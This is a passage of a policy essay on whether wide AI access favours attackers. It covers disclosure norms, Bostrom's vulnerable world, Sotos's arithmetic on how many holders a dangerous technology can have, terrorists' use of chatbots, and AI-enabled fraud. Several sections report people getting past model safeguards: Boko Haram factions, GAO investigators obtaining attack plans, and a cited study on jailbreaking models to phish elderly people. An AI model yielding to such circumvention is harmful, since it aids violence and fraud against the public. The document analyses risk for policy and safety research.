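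Two of the model's assumptions are doubtful, one biased towards attackers and the other towards defenders. Attackers and defenders who use similar tools will probably find more of the same flaws than the model assumes, which Garfinkel and Dafoe show would favour defenders. The model also assumes that no new flaws appear, but programmers keep adding new code and making new mistakes. Garfinkel and Dafoe expect defenders to win in the long run only if defenders find most of their own flaws, and find them faster than new ones appear.

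### When publishing knowledge helps defenders

In February 2019 OpenAI held back the full version of GPT-2, an early text-writing model, because people might use it to mass-produce fake reviews and fake news. Critics argued that secrecy leaves defenders uninformed and barely slows attackers. They drew on computer security, where researchers normally publish the flaws they find after giving the software's maker time to fix them. Two master's students at Brown University built and released their own version of GPT-2, partly to show that holding it back was futile.

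*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) examines whether that argument applies outside computer security. It argues that a publication gives attackers little if they would have got the knowledge anyway or lack the skill to use it. Publication most helps attackers in what the paper calls a "Goldilocks zone", who can apply the knowledge but could not have discovered it. How much it helps defenders also depends on whether a good remedy exists and how hard it is to get everyone to adopt it.

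Software flaws do well on these tests. Programmers can often write a fix within weeks, the fix removes the flaw completely, and many computers install it automatically. Attackers also have a good chance of finding the flaw on their own.

In some fields, publishing a method helps attackers more than defenders. In 2003 a researcher showed how to work out a building's master key from one of its ordinary keys, and the only complete remedy was to stop using master-key locks. Publishing methods of enriching uranium in the 1960s would have helped countries build nuclear weapons without helping anyone build better bunkers or otherwise survive an attack.

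Shevlane and Dafoe thought that much misuse of AI would resemble these harder cases, because it exploits ordinary social habits. They cite criminals who used an artificial voice to impersonate a chief executive by phone. The fraud worked because people recognise each other by voice, a habit too useful to give up. Software that detects fakes may not solve the problem. When researchers ran AI-written news articles through a detector and removed those it caught, the detector had more trouble with the rest until they retrained it on many new examples. A forger who has a copy of the detector can filter articles the same way.

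They tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would make misuse worse in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does. They left out the other benefits of open science, so this is not a case against publishing in general. The conclusion also needs updating, because AI models can now find software flaws, which puts some of what AI does in the field where disclosure works best. But a model that explains a method and carries out some of the steps also takes less skill to use than a research paper, which should extend the Goldilocks zone to less skilled people.

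Shevlane and Dafoe also reject the excuse that somebody else will publish the same thing soon. They want researchers to ask, "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?" This question partly addresses the problem of small marginal risks that compound.

### What decides the balance

**Whether flaws are finite and fixable** matters most, because the part of Garfinkel and Dafoe's pattern that favours defenders depends on flaws running out. *When Discovery Outpaces Remediation* (2026) instead models a company whose systems keep acquiring new flaws. In that model, finding flaws faster isn't enough to protect the company. It also has to repair them faster, expose fewer systems to attack, and connect its systems less closely so that one break-in doesn't lead to others.

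**How fast fixes spread** can matter more than how good the tools are. Suppose a company can test and install 50 fixes a week, and a new tool raises the number of flaws it learns about from 40 a week to 80. The company used to keep up, but after ten weeks it has a backlog of 300. In *When Discovery Outpaces Remediation*, overloaded staff also become worse at choosing which flaws to fix first. *Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026) adds that the number of attackers who target a flaw can grow for as long as it stays open, much as each case of an infectious disease can cause more. The paper treats finding flaws and fixing them as separate bottlenecks, so money spent on one may achieve little if the other is holding the defender back.

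A fix can even help attackers for a while, because it shows them where the flaw was. GLM-5.3's Firefox exploits depended on this.

**Whether one successful attack is enough** to cause a disaster depends on the kind of harm. A thief who steals from one in a thousand of a bank's customers makes some money but doesn't bring down the bank, while a single release of a pathogen can start an epidemic. Where one success could be disastrous, reducing the average number of successful attacks is not much comfort, and defenders need a way to limit the damage after an attack succeeds.

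**The weakest defender** matters because attackers can choose their targets. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025), a paper on organisations that lag in security, points out that Garfinkel and Dafoe's reassuring result assumes that defenders invest. In the illustration, an organisation that never installs a fix has 100 × *p* usable flaws, and that number only rises as tools improve. The same AI can therefore make a large bank safer and a small clinic less safe. A supplier can partly protect such organisations by updating their software for them.

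**Who gets the tool first** can matter more than the other factors for a time. If defenders in the illustration have a tool that finds 90 per cent of flaws while attackers still have one that finds 50 per cent, and owners install every fix, attackers can use 5 flaws. If the tools are swapped, attackers can use 45. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, apply this to AI that speeds up AI research. Faster progress could bring both defences and means of attack sooner, so the order in which they arrive matters. They also warn that people and institutions may not speed up with the technology. A four-month head start helps an organisation much less if it takes six months to approve an update.

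A lead also stops helping once an ability nears its limit and followers catch up. Pilz and colleagues note that the outcome then depends on whether the ability itself favours attack or defence.

### Why one answer cannot serve for every harm

Fraud exploits human trust, which nobody can patch like software, and a scammer can profit from a few successes among thousands of calls. Banks can still delay or block a suspicious payment after the customer has believed the lie.

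Software flaws can be fixed and the fixes are very easy to copy, so wide access could eventually favour defenders. Until then, attackers can concentrate on whoever is slowest to update.

In **biology**, an attacker may need to succeed only once, and some viruses, including HIV, still have no vaccine. Pilz and colleagues give the example of a very capable model for predicting protein behaviour, which might still fail to find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a weaker model. But an attacker also has to succeed at difficult laboratory work.

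In **information**, large platforms have the staff and computing power to look for machine-made content. But telling people to trust less of what they see is a poor remedy, because they may also stop believing true things.

The *International AI Safety Report* doesn't give a single verdict either. It describes the balance between attack and defence in hacking as critical but changeable, cites a study that found that biosecurity favours attackers, and leaves open how AI will affect the balance in either field. That position is reasonable, but it means the third step of the argument, that attack beats defence, has to be judged separately for each harm.

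### Has the balance ever shifted for long?

Sceptics think people who predict a lasting advantage for attackers have a poor record. Computing has become about ten million times cheaper since the 1970s, for criminals as well as everyone else, and hackers have not overrun the internet. The cost of reading a human genome has fallen about a millionfold without a noticeable rise in biological attacks. Deaths in war per head varied enormously between 1400 and 2013 but show almost no long-term trend, even though armies went from swords to missiles.

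*A theory of equilibrium in the offense-defense balance* argues that shifts in the balance partly correct themselves, because the more damage an attack threatens, the more defenders can afford to spend on preventing it. Suppose that $10,000 of drones could destroy a $10 billion aircraft carrier. Rather than lose all its carriers, the navy would buy any defence that stops the drones and costs less than the carriers are worth.

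This is a good reason to distrust forecasts in which attackers get a new tool and defenders carry on as before. But it only sets an upper limit on the harm. If the cheapest defence against the drones costs $1 billion, the navy keeps its carriers but spends 100,000 times as much as the attacker. A society could survive many such attacks and still end up much poorer.

The explanation also works best when one owner would bear all the losses. If 10,000 small firms would each lose $50,000 in an attack, and a defence costs each firm $1 million to run alone, no firm will buy it, although together they stand to lose $500 million. They need a shared supplier or a government to protect them at a lower cost per firm, which takes organisation as well as money.

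Sceptics add that most attackers have something to defend. An invading army must hold the territory it captures, and a criminal gang has to protect its computers from rivals and the police. This is true of states and of most criminals who want to keep their profits, but not of someone who wants to start an epidemic and doesn't expect to survive it.

The historical record is weaker evidence than it looks, because the death rate in war depends on how often governments choose to fight and on medicine, as well as on whether attack is easier than defence. The death rate can therefore stay level while the balance between attack and defence changes. Garfinkel and Dafoe mention the common view that machine guns and barbed wire had shifted the balance towards defence by 1914, and that European powers failed to foresee a war of attrition because they had not recognised the change. Armies eventually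 adapted, but a shift that lasts only a few years can still do immense damage.

Nuclear weapons are the clearest exception. Shevlane and Dafoe observe that no adequate protection against them exists, so anyone attacking a city with them has had the advantage since 1945. Some scholars credit cities' survival since then to deterrence, the fear of being destroyed in return, although Chan and colleagues note that others dispute whether the spread of nuclear weapons has made the world more peaceful. Deterrence requires knowing whom to punish, which is feasible with a handful of nuclear-armed governments but much harder with an anonymous attacker among millions of people who have downloaded the same AI model.

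## Does danger grow with the number of people who hold dangerous tools?

Giving more people dangerous tools increases the danger only if some of them both want to cause mass harm and are able to. Very few people have ever wanted to, and the best evidence so far shows AI helping established armed groups rather than creating new mass killers. The concern about numbers is still serious, because with a destructive enough weapon, one willing person among millions could cause mass harm.

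### Joy's warning and Bostrom's urn

The computer scientist Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, brought the argument to a wide public in *Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000). He warned about genetics, robotics and nanotechnology (engineering at the scale of molecules). A nuclear bomb takes rare materials and large facilities. Joy thought the newer technologies would need neither, so individuals and small groups could do enormous damage with knowledge alone. He called this "knowledge-enabled mass destruction".

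Bostrom generalised this worry into a hypothesis. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial inventions, grey ones are harmful or mixed, and a black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Bostrom thinks humanity has avoided black balls through luck rather than care, and it cannot uninvent a technology.

Bostrom's main illustration is a thought experiment called "easy nukes". In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard worked out the idea of a nuclear chain reaction. Building a bomb turned out to require several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make. Bostrom asks what would have happened if a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery had been enough. Szilard could not have persuaded other physicists to keep quiet without telling some of them why. If a government had banned nuclear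 physics, students would have wondered why, and some would have guessed. In Bostrom's optimistic version, governments might have confiscated glass and batteries, searched homes and executed anyone caught with the parts after the first few cities were destroyed. In his pessimistic version, law and order collapses and factions fight civil wars with nuclear weapons.

A few hundred people, out of billions, would be enough to cause this if each destroyed a single city, whether from hatred, revenge, greed, delusion or curiosity.

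Bostrom's hypothesis that some technology would devastate civilisation applies only while the world stays in what he calls the semi-anarchic default condition, which has three features:

1. **Weak preventive policing.** States can't watch people closely enough to stop nearly every individual or small group from doing something that almost everyone condemns.
2. **Weak global governance.** States have no reliable way to solve problems that need all of them to cooperate, especially when national security is at stake.
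3. **Diverse motives.** Most people and governments pursue ordinary interests, but a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. Bostrom calls these few the "apocalyptic residual".

The more damage a weapon does, the harder it can be to make and still threaten civilisation. Suppose five semi-skilled people could build one small nuclear bomb in a year. Bostrom thinks most cities would probably survive. If five such people could instead use the year to make a disease that kills billions, he expects civilisation would fall within a few years.

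Bostrom also describes a danger that doesn't require anyone to want mass destruction. Very many people with ordinary motives each do slight damage, and the total is devastating, as with greenhouse gas emissions. Fraud and AI-generated content fit this description better than they fit his "easy nukes" scenario, in which a small group or even one person can easily cause mass destruction, because people profit from fraud and such content.

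Bostrom considers it an open question whether the urn contains a black ball, but he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it doesn't.

### Is it getting easier to kill many people?

The economist Robin Hanson doubts that the real world is moving towards Bostrom's "easy nukes". Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, noted that many people in technology believed that guns, bombs, germs, planes and hacking were letting ever smaller groups do ever more damage, but he had yet to see a data series showing this trend for any of them.

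He quoted two people who agreed with him. The writer Kevin Kelly said that someone working alone can kill no more people today than 200 or 2,000 years ago. The researcher Anders Sandberg had looked for a strong trend in the damage done by small groups and found none. By Sandberg's estimate, an assault rifle and a nuclear weapon are about equally lethal per dollar, and the heavier weapons need large teams to support them.

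Kelly's claim is too strong. In 2015 a Germanwings co-pilot locked the captain out of the cockpit and flew an airliner into a mountain, killing the other 149 people on board. But he could do this only because an airline had trained him and trusted him with the aircraft. This fits Sandberg's point that people usually get access to the most destructive tools through an organisation. Open-weight models are unusual because nobody has to trust the person who downloads one.

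The lack of a trend is good evidence against a steady rise in danger, but weaker evidence against a black ball, which would break with any earlier trend. If a catastrophe has a 1 per cent chance of happening each year, there is an 82 per cent chance that 20 years will pass without it. At 10 per cent a year, that chance falls to 12 per cent. A quiet record can therefore rule out a high risk, but it is only weak evidence against a small one.

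Hanson also objected to reasoning from extreme cases, citing the lawyers' saying that "bad cases make bad law". It is very hard to weigh improbable disasters that only a stronger government could prevent against improbable disasters that only a stronger government could cause. This objection applies more to the worldwide surveillance that Bostrom considers as a remedy than to his account of the danger.

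### Sotos's arithmetic

Sotos (2017), in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*, put the argument into a formula. John Sotos, a physician, wanted to explain why astronomers have found no sign of other civilisations, but his model works for any means of ruin. Let *E* be the number of people, groups or states that hold a means of ending civilisation, and *P* the chance that any one of them uses it in a given year. The chance that civilisation lasts *y* years is

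*C*(*y*) = (1 − *P*)^(*E* × *y*).

Each holder refrains for a year with probability 1 − *P*. Civilisation survives only if every holder refrains every year, so the formula multiplies together one factor of 1 − *P* for each holder in each year. With *E* holders and a small *P*, the average wait for disaster is about 1/(*E* × *P*) years. Half of all such civilisations would be gone within about 0.7/(*E* × *P*) years, the median wait.

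Suppose *P* is one in ten million. With a thousand holders the average wait is 10,000 years, and with a million holders it is ten years. Sotos assumes that the weapon always works. If only one attempt in a hundred succeeds, the wait with a million holders rises to 1,000 years.

| Holders | Attempts that succeed | Average wait | Chance of disaster within ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | All | 10,000 years | 0.1 per cent |
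| 1,000,000 | All | 10 years | 63 per cent |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 100 | 1,000 years | 1 per cent |

To get a rough idea of how large *E* could become, Sotos counted the names on scientific articles about genetic techniques. More than 1.5 million appeared between 2008 and 2015, almost 180,000 of them on five or more articles. He says that far fewer people engineer organisms, and he uses the count to show how many could quickly learn a dangerous technique if someone discovered one. If all 180,000 could end civilisation, which Sotos doesn't claim, and *P* were one in ten million, the median wait would be about 39 years.

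Sotos also defines a holder strictly, as someone who can make or obtain the weapon and deliver it on a sufficient scale. He puts *E* for nuclear weapons at about two, the leaders of the United States and Russia, even though nuclear weapon designs are fairly well known. The hundreds of millions of people who use AI are therefore not holders in his sense. AI would add to *E* only people whose last obstacle was missing knowledge. In biology, the number of such people depends on how much of the laboratory work they can learn from a model.

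### What the formula leaves out

**People influence one another.** The formula treats holders as independent, but twenty members of one terrorist cell make one decision together. If attempts come in clusters, the wait for the first can be longer than the formula predicts. Suppose there is an average of one attempt per decade. If attempts are independent, the chance of a decade without any is 37 per cent. If they come in clusters of five, with the same average, the chance is 82 per cent. This is reassuring if a single successful attack would destroy a society. For attacks that a society can survive, clusters are worse, because the second attack arrives before anyone has repaired the damage from the first. Bostrom adds that people would be more likely to think of destroying a city once someone had done it.

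**Nobody knows *P*.** Sotos gives every holder the same *P* and calls the result a best case, because survival becomes less likely if some holders are more dangerous than others. At the extreme, someone who learned the technique in order to use it would have a *P* of 1. Uncertainty about the average *P*, however, makes survival more likely. If there are a million holders and *P* is equally likely to be zero or two in ten million, the chance of surviving ten years is 57 per cent, because *P* is zero in half the cases. If *P* were known to be one in ten million, which is the same average, the chance would be 37 per cent. No large group has ever held such a weapon, so any estimate of *P* could easily be wrong by a factor of a thousand, and the estimated wait would be wrong by the same factor.

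***E* changes over time.** Sotos calculates that a median wait of 600 years falls to about 190 if the number of holders grows by 1 per cent a year. Access to AI has grown much faster than that. Sotos accepts that a good defence could reduce *E* sharply. But he doubts that defenders could keep *E* at zero, because each new kind of attack might need its own remedy, and people would have to make it, distribute it and decide in time to use it.

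**Failed attempts change what happens next.** In the last row of the table, society would see about 99 failures, one every ten years, before the first success. Police would learn what to look for and governments would restrict materials, although other attackers might also learn from the mistakes. A low success rate therefore gives a society more time before the first disaster, and also warnings, which it would not get if every attempt succeeded.

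**People who want to cause mass harm may be less able to do it.** Suppose that among 5 billion adults, one in a million wants to cause mass death and one in a thousand has the skill. If the two traits were unrelated, about five people would have both. But if people who want mass death are one-tenth as likely as others to complete the years of study and teamwork involved, the expected number falls to 0.5.

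This last assumption matters most for AI. Long training keeps out people who are impatient, isolated or erratic, and gives teachers and colleagues a chance to notice them. If a model made the training unnecessary for one adult in ten, whatever their character, the expected number of people with both the wish and the skill would rise from 0.5 to about 500. The good behaviour of today's specialists is therefore poor evidence of how a much larger, less selected group would behave. However, people who want mass death might give up at some other obstacle, such as obtaining materials, in which case the number would hardly change.

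### Dynamite and the attacks that did not happen

Earlier weapons give some evidence about what people do when destructive power becomes easy to obtain. Alfred Nobel patented dynamite in 1867 for mining and construction. It was far more powerful than gunpowder, and one person could carry it. Within about fifteen years, revolutionaries in several countries were using it. Irish republicans bombed British cities in the early 1880s, and anarchists later attacked cafés, theatres and parliaments. In *Power to the People* (2020), the political scientist Audrey Kurth Cronin uses this history to explain which technologies violent groups adopt. She argues that they favour tools that are cheap, simple, easy to carry and hide, already on sale, and useful for many purposes.

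AI chatbots have most of these qualities, so Cronin's account predicts that violent groups will use them, but not that order will fail. Dynamite frightened governments for decades without bringing down a state. One of the worst bombings of the period, on Wall Street in 1920, killed 38 people. Anarchists killed some of their most prominent victims with older weapons, stabbing the French president in 1894 and shooting the king of Italy in 1900 and the American president in 1901.

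Governments also responded, as when Britain passed a strict law on explosives in 1883, during the Irish bombing campaign. Dynamite was a physical product, so states could license sellers and trace what they sold, which they can't do with a model that people have already copied.

Since then the means of killing dozens of people have become common. Hundreds of millions of people can drive a heavy vehicle into a crowd, and very few do. This suggests motive limits mass killing more than means do, at least at that scale. Groups that wanted to kill far more people have mostly lacked the ability. Al-Qaeda spent heavily on chemical, biological and radiological weapons in the 1990s and early 2000s without showing that it could use them in a serious attack. So the rarity of the worst attacks doesn't prove that nobody would carry them out if they became easy. Bostrom thinks al-Qaeda and Aum Shinrikyo,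 both of which sought nuclear and biological weapons, would probably have used them.

### How violent groups have used AI

*Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) divides the expected harm from catastrophic terrorism into how often people attempt attacks, how often they succeed and how much damage a successful attack does, which is a more practical breakdown than Sotos's *P*. The paper concludes that more wars among smaller powers would probably increase that harm, and that the success rate is the factor most likely to rise. The best-documented use of AI by a terrorist group fits this pattern.

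Antonia Juelich, a researcher at the Cambridge Programme on AI Science & Policy, held 57 face-to-face interviews with 27 former members of Boko Haram, a jihadist movement in and around northeast Nigeria, according to HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks*. They said both main factions used AI to help with weapons, tactics, security and reviews of past missions. ASIS International's *Terrorist Groups Use AI as a Battle Consultant* adds that the factions set up AI teams of five to 20 people. Trainers from the Islamic State began teaching one faction around 2023 and supplied it with encrypted laptops and paid subscriptions. A former commander described the models' safeguards as a manageable obstacle.

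Before this study, most researchers thought jihadists were slow to adopt AI and used it mainly for propaganda. Juelich told the news agency AFP that adoption had been "much faster, more extensive and more systematic than we thought" (eNCA, *From bombmaking to motorcycle tweaks*).

The study is good evidence that the group used AI and found it helpful, but weaker evidence of how much AI helped. It relies on the memories of people who have left the group and has no similar group without AI for comparison. Most of the use was in 2024, and AI companies replied that their safeguards had improved a great deal since. Boko Haram was also deadly long before it had chatbots, and the conflict has killed about 43,000 people since the movement emerged in the early 2000s.

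In Sotos's terms, AI added little to *E* here, because these people were already fighting a war, but it probably raised their success rate. They used leading commercial models, some through paid accounts, so they did not have to wait for anyone to release weights. Keeping a model closed therefore doesn't ensure that its developer notices misuse.

More recent tests suggest that this remains a problem. In spring 2026, investigators from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the US government for Congress, posed as ordinary users of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* reports that each chatbot produced a feasible attack plan in under 12 hours. Two plans were for bombings meant to cause mass casualties, and two were for attacks on the electrical grid. Safeguards reacted every time, sometimes by suspending the account, but the investigators got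 past them with common techniques.

None of the information was new, but GAO found that the models had done in hours what would otherwise take weeks or months. Planning is only part of an attack, though, and government investigators may be better than most would-be attackers at spotting a good plan. The time saved would matter most to people who would otherwise give up because planning takes too long, and nobody knows how many there are.

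AI might also affect whether people attempt violence at all. On Christmas Day 2021, police arrested Jaswant Singh Chail, who was carrying a crossbow, at Windsor Castle. He and a chatbot he regarded as his girlfriend had discussed his plan to kill Queen Elizabeth II. He needed no technical help, so if the chatbot had any effect, it was on his resolve. One case can't show whether chatbots encourage more people to commit violence than they dissuade.

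### Will AI transform terrorism?

Many terrorism specialists expect gradual change. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, published in July 2026 by the American think tank CSIS, predicts that AI's effect will be "cumulative rather than revolutionary", with propaganda and recruitment among the most important uses. The history of terrorism partly supports this. Terrorists took up newspapers, television and social media early because they want an audience, but for attacks they have mostly relied on whatever was cheap and familiar.

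Sceptics can also point to a series of warnings that did not come true. In 2009 President Obama warned that terrorists could do great damage with a few keystrokes. As of mid-2026, nobody had confidently traced a destructive cyberattack to a terrorist organisation. Lawson (2026), in *The 9/11 Lesson for AI?*, argues that such warnings do harm. He says that excitement about high-tech threats in the late 1990s helped distract the United States from the growing danger of Islamic extremism, and that officials are now repeating the mistake with AI.

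The attacks of September 2001 can also support the opposite conclusion. The hijackers killed nearly 3,000 people by combining knives and ordinary airliners in a new way, so past attacks were a poor guide to what was possible. If AI mainly helps people plan, terrorists' preference for simple weapons is less reassuring than it looks. Even Broekaert and Clarke, who set out to give a sober account of the Islamic State's use of AI, tell counterterrorism agencies not to overlook rare, unforeseen events or the problem of open models.

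The Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, from October 2026, takes the possibility of a large attack more seriously. In a pre-mortem, people imagine that something has already gone wrong and work out how it happened. The paper describes mistakes by developers, distributors and governments that could contribute to an attack, and ends with nine predictions about the first major one involving hacking, biology or chemistry. Unlike most warnings about AI, the predictions are specific enough for events to prove them wrong. The lead author, Stephen Casper, also led the review of open-weight safeguards. Juelich is a co-author, so the paper is not fully independent of the Boko Haram study.

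Casper explained the paper's reasoning to the *Harvard Gazette* (Pazzanese, 2026, *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?*). He counts an attack as major if it causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. He expects that a very large AI-enabled attack would probably involve either an open-weight model or a leading closed model with poor safeguards. The second category may include many closed models, since GAO got past the safeguards of all four closed services it tested. The prediction would be wrong only if the attackers used a well-protected closed model.

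The sceptics' view is closer to the Belfer paper's than it first appears. An attack that killed 60 people would be both major by Casper's definition and compatible with a gradual change in terrorism. It would fall far short of disorder, since many countries have suffered worse attacks without losing control. The two sides mainly disagree about whether AI will let small groups do things that were previously beyond them. Juelich's interviews and GAO's tests show people doing familiar things faster and, by their own account, better, but they don't show people gaining new abilities of that kind.

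Developers and governments mostly test for help with hacking and with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but the documented cases involve other weapons. Boko Haram, for example, asked for help with guns, bombs and drones. An opinion article in Breaking Defense (2026) urges AI companies to treat conventional attacks as seriously as the more exotic ones and to hire experts on terrorism. It also warns that one major attack could lead to hasty and heavy-handed regulation. Such an attack could therefore have a large political effect even if it did not itself threaten public order.

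## Has AI made fraud more common and more costly?

Far more people are willing to steal than to kill, so wide access to AI should affect fraud sooner than it affects terrorism. AI has made scams cheaper to run and, in several trials, more convincing. Reported fraud losses in the United States reached a record in 2025, but they were already rising quickly before chatbots were widely available, and nobody has measured how much of the later rise AI caused.

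### Why scammers wanted gullible victims

Most scams take a lot of work. A scammer has to write to strangers, answer those who reply and win their trust, sometimes over months. AI can now do much of this. It can write fluently in most major languages, tailor a message to what the recipient has posted online, imitate voices and faces, and keep up a long conversation without a paid worker.

Email scammers used to tell absurd stories because it saved them labour. *Why Do Nigerian Scammers Say They are From Nigeria?* (2012), by the Microsoft researcher Cormac Herley, points out that people who reply but never pay waste the scammer's time. A ridiculous tale of West African riches puts off nearly everyone except the people most likely to pay. Herley calculated that if good targets become ten times rarer, a scammer may find only a thousandth as many victims, because far fewer people are then worth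 the effort.

*LLMs and Phishing*, an April 2023 essay by Bruce Schneier and Barath Raghavan published on Schneier on Security, extends this argument to chatbots. If conversation costs almost nothing, a scammer no longer needs to put off sceptical people and can tell a more believable story. Suppose a scammer can send the same people either a far-fetched email or a plausible one, and each victim pays $500.

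| Story | Replies | Victims who pay | Profit if each conversation costs $50 | Profit if each costs 50 cents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Far-fetched | 100 | 20 | $5,000 | $9,950 |
| Plausible | 1,000 | 50 | −$25,000 | $24,500 |

A scammer who relies on human labour can make money only with the far-fetched story. If a chatbot does the work instead, the plausible story is more profitable, and the number of victims rises from 20 to 50 even though people are no more gullible than before.

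Cheap first approaches have a similar effect. A scam is profitable when its success rate is higher than the cost of an approach divided by the gain from a success. If a success brings $500 and each approach costs $2, the scammer needs to succeed more than once in 250 attempts. At 2 cents an approach, the scammer needs to succeed only more than once in 25,000. Groups of people who hardly ever fall for scams then become worth targeting.

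Some costs don't fall with the price of text, however. A scammer still needs accounts to receive the money and people to launder it.

### AI against human scammers

Phishing means sending messages that trick people into clicking a harmful link or giving away a password, and spear phishing tailors those messages to the recipient. *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, 2026) reports the newest and largest trial, in which researchers sent test emails to 7,741 addresses at a university. About 4 per cent of recipients clicked the link in a generic email, whether a person or an AI had written it. When AI searched the web for each recipient and tailored the email, 10 per cent clicked. When a security researcher spent seven minutes on each of 100 emails, 24 per cent clicked.

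In this trial, tailoring made the phishing emails more effective, but fluent writing alone did not. AI was worse at tailoring than the researcher, but its emails cost about 3 cents each. The university had warned staff that a phishing exercise was coming, which probably lowered all the success rates.

In an older trial, phishing emails written by AI worked as well as those written by human experts. Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, divided 101 volunteers into four groups. Ordinary phishing emails got 12 per cent of their recipients to click, emails by human experts and emails by AI each got 54 per cent, and AI emails that a person had checked got 56 per cent. But the experts wrote one email for their whole group, while the AI wrote a separate one for each person, which may be why AI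 matched people here and fell behind them in the university trial.

Heiding and colleagues also estimated profits, assuming that 2.35 per cent of clicks lead to a payment, a typical rate in legitimate marketing, and that each payment brings $136. An expert who spends half an hour on each email would then earn about $3.50 an hour, less than the average Russian wage. An AI system that needs a minute of human attention per email would earn about $100 an hour and repay its development cost of roughly $16,000 after about 10,000 emails. If only 10 per cent of people click, as in the university trial, that would take about 90,000 emails. Both estimates overstate how profitable the scam is because they leave out the work of turning a click into money, the labour that mattered most in Herley's account.

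Older people may be easier targets, but the evidence is limited. In *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*, Heiding and Lermen (2025) sent AI-written emails to 108 older volunteers in California, and 12 of them clicked at least once. The trial included no human-written emails for comparison.

Long scams take far more money from each victim than a phishing email does. In romance-baiting, a stranger befriends or courts someone online for weeks and then steers them to a fake investment site. Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025), in *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, had 22 volunteers exchange messages with two partners for a week without telling them that one was an AI. On the last day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app. The AI persuaded 46 per cent of the volunteers (about ten people), and the human partners persuaded 18 per cent (about four).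 The human partners were university staff with six hours of training, and the two partners recommended different apps, so the trial doesn't show that AI would persuade more people than a professional scammer.

Gressel and colleagues also interviewed 145 people from scam compounds, sites mostly in Southeast Asia where criminal gangs make trafficked workers run these scams. All 34 people interviewed from late 2024 onwards reported using ChatGPT daily, mainly to translate messages, polish them and draft replies. In one operation of about 300 people, 87 per cent of the staff did the scripted chatting that AI could most easily take over. The gangs had not replaced them, because trafficked labour was still cheaper than AI. As of 2025, then, AI was making human scammers more productive but had not fully brought about the nearly free conversation in the illustration above.

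These trials used models well behind the best of late 2026, so they probably understate what AI can do now. They also show that fraud doesn't require the newest models. Czybik and colleagues tailored their emails with small open-weight models on a single data-centre graphics card, and the compounds used a closed service. Releasing another leading model's weights would therefore probably add little to the risk of email fraud, because the tools for it are already widely available.

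### Cloned voices and faces

Software can imitate a voice from a short recording. *The Voiceprint Fallacy* (2026) reports a 2025 experiment with clones of more than 200 speakers. Listeners took a clone and the real person for the same speaker about 80 per cent of the time, and recognised a recording as AI-made only about 60 per cent of the time. Clones were less convincing in a later test, *VIPBench* (2026), where a clone was judged to be a different speaker from the person it imitated in 41 per cent of responses. But a scammer who rings many people can succeed without fooling all of them.

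The best-known theft using faked video took place in Hong Kong. In January 2024 a finance employee at the local office of Arup, a British engineering company, received a message that seemed to come from the company's chief financial officer in Britain and asked for a secret transaction. The employee suspected a scam but stopped doubting after joining a video call with the chief financial officer and several colleagues, who looked and sounded right but were all fake. The employee made 15 transfers to five bank accounts, totaling HK$200 million (about $25 million), and discovered the fraud only after contacting head office.

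Hong Kong police announced the case in February 2024, and Arup confirmed in May that it was the victim. Police believed the thieves had prepared the video in advance from public recordings, so it probably didn't have to support an unscripted conversation. Calling the chief financial officer on a known number would have exposed the fraud, however convincing the video was.

### What the loss figures show

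Americans reported losing a record $16 billion or so to fraud in 2025, about 25 per cent more than in 2024, according to the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency. Scams in which the thief poses as, for example, a bank or a government office accounted for $3.5 billion of that. The FBI separately counted nearly $21 billion in losses to internet crime, from just over a million complaints, according to HSToday's *Cryptocurrency, AI and Cyber Scams Cost U.S. Almost $21 Billion in 2025*. In Britain, payment fraud rose by only 4 per cent, to £1.28 billion. FStech's *UK fraud losses rise to £1.28bn despite reforms* reports this from the figures of UK Finance, the banks' trade body.

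Most fraud victims never report it. *Five Fraud Stats From 2025* cites a law enforcement estimate that between 2 and 6.7 per cent do, and an FTC estimate that Americans actually lost $196 billion in a single year. The Consumer Federation of America's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026) gives a lower total for 2025. These estimates are too far apart for anyone to be confident about how much is really lost.

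The FBI's 2025 figures also include, for the first time, a count of complaints that mention AI. There were just over 22,000, with losses of $893 million, according to iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats*. The table compares iTnews' figures with the totals from the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) for each type of scam.

| Type of crime, 2025 | All reported losses | Losses in complaints that mention AI | Share |
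|---|---|---|---|
| Investment scams | $8.6 billion | $632 million | 7 per cent |
| Fake business emails | $3 billion | $30 million | 1 per cent |
| Romance scams | $929 million | $19 million | 2 per cent |
| All internet crime | $21 billion | $893 million | 4 per cent |

Distress calls in a cloned voice, the AI scam that families probably hear most about, accounted for about $5 million.

These shares are a poor measure of how much fraud involves AI. Victims mention AI only if they notice it, and a well-translated message gives no sign of it. The 2 per cent share for romance scams looks too low, given that every worker interviewed in the scam compounds used ChatGPT. Victims probably also mention AI in some scams that didn't use it. In *Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026), listeners did worse than chance at telling AI voices from human ones in scam calls, and often mistook real people for machines.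 Some investment victims may mention AI only because the fake investment claimed to use it. The Consumer Federation of America puts the true cost of AI-enabled fraud at $6.3 billion, but that is the FBI's figure multiplied by about seven, the same multiple it uses for losses overall, so the estimate adds no new evidence about AI. Bengio and colleagues also find that AI scams are well documented but that systematic data on how common and severe they are is limited.

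### How much of the rise is due to AI?

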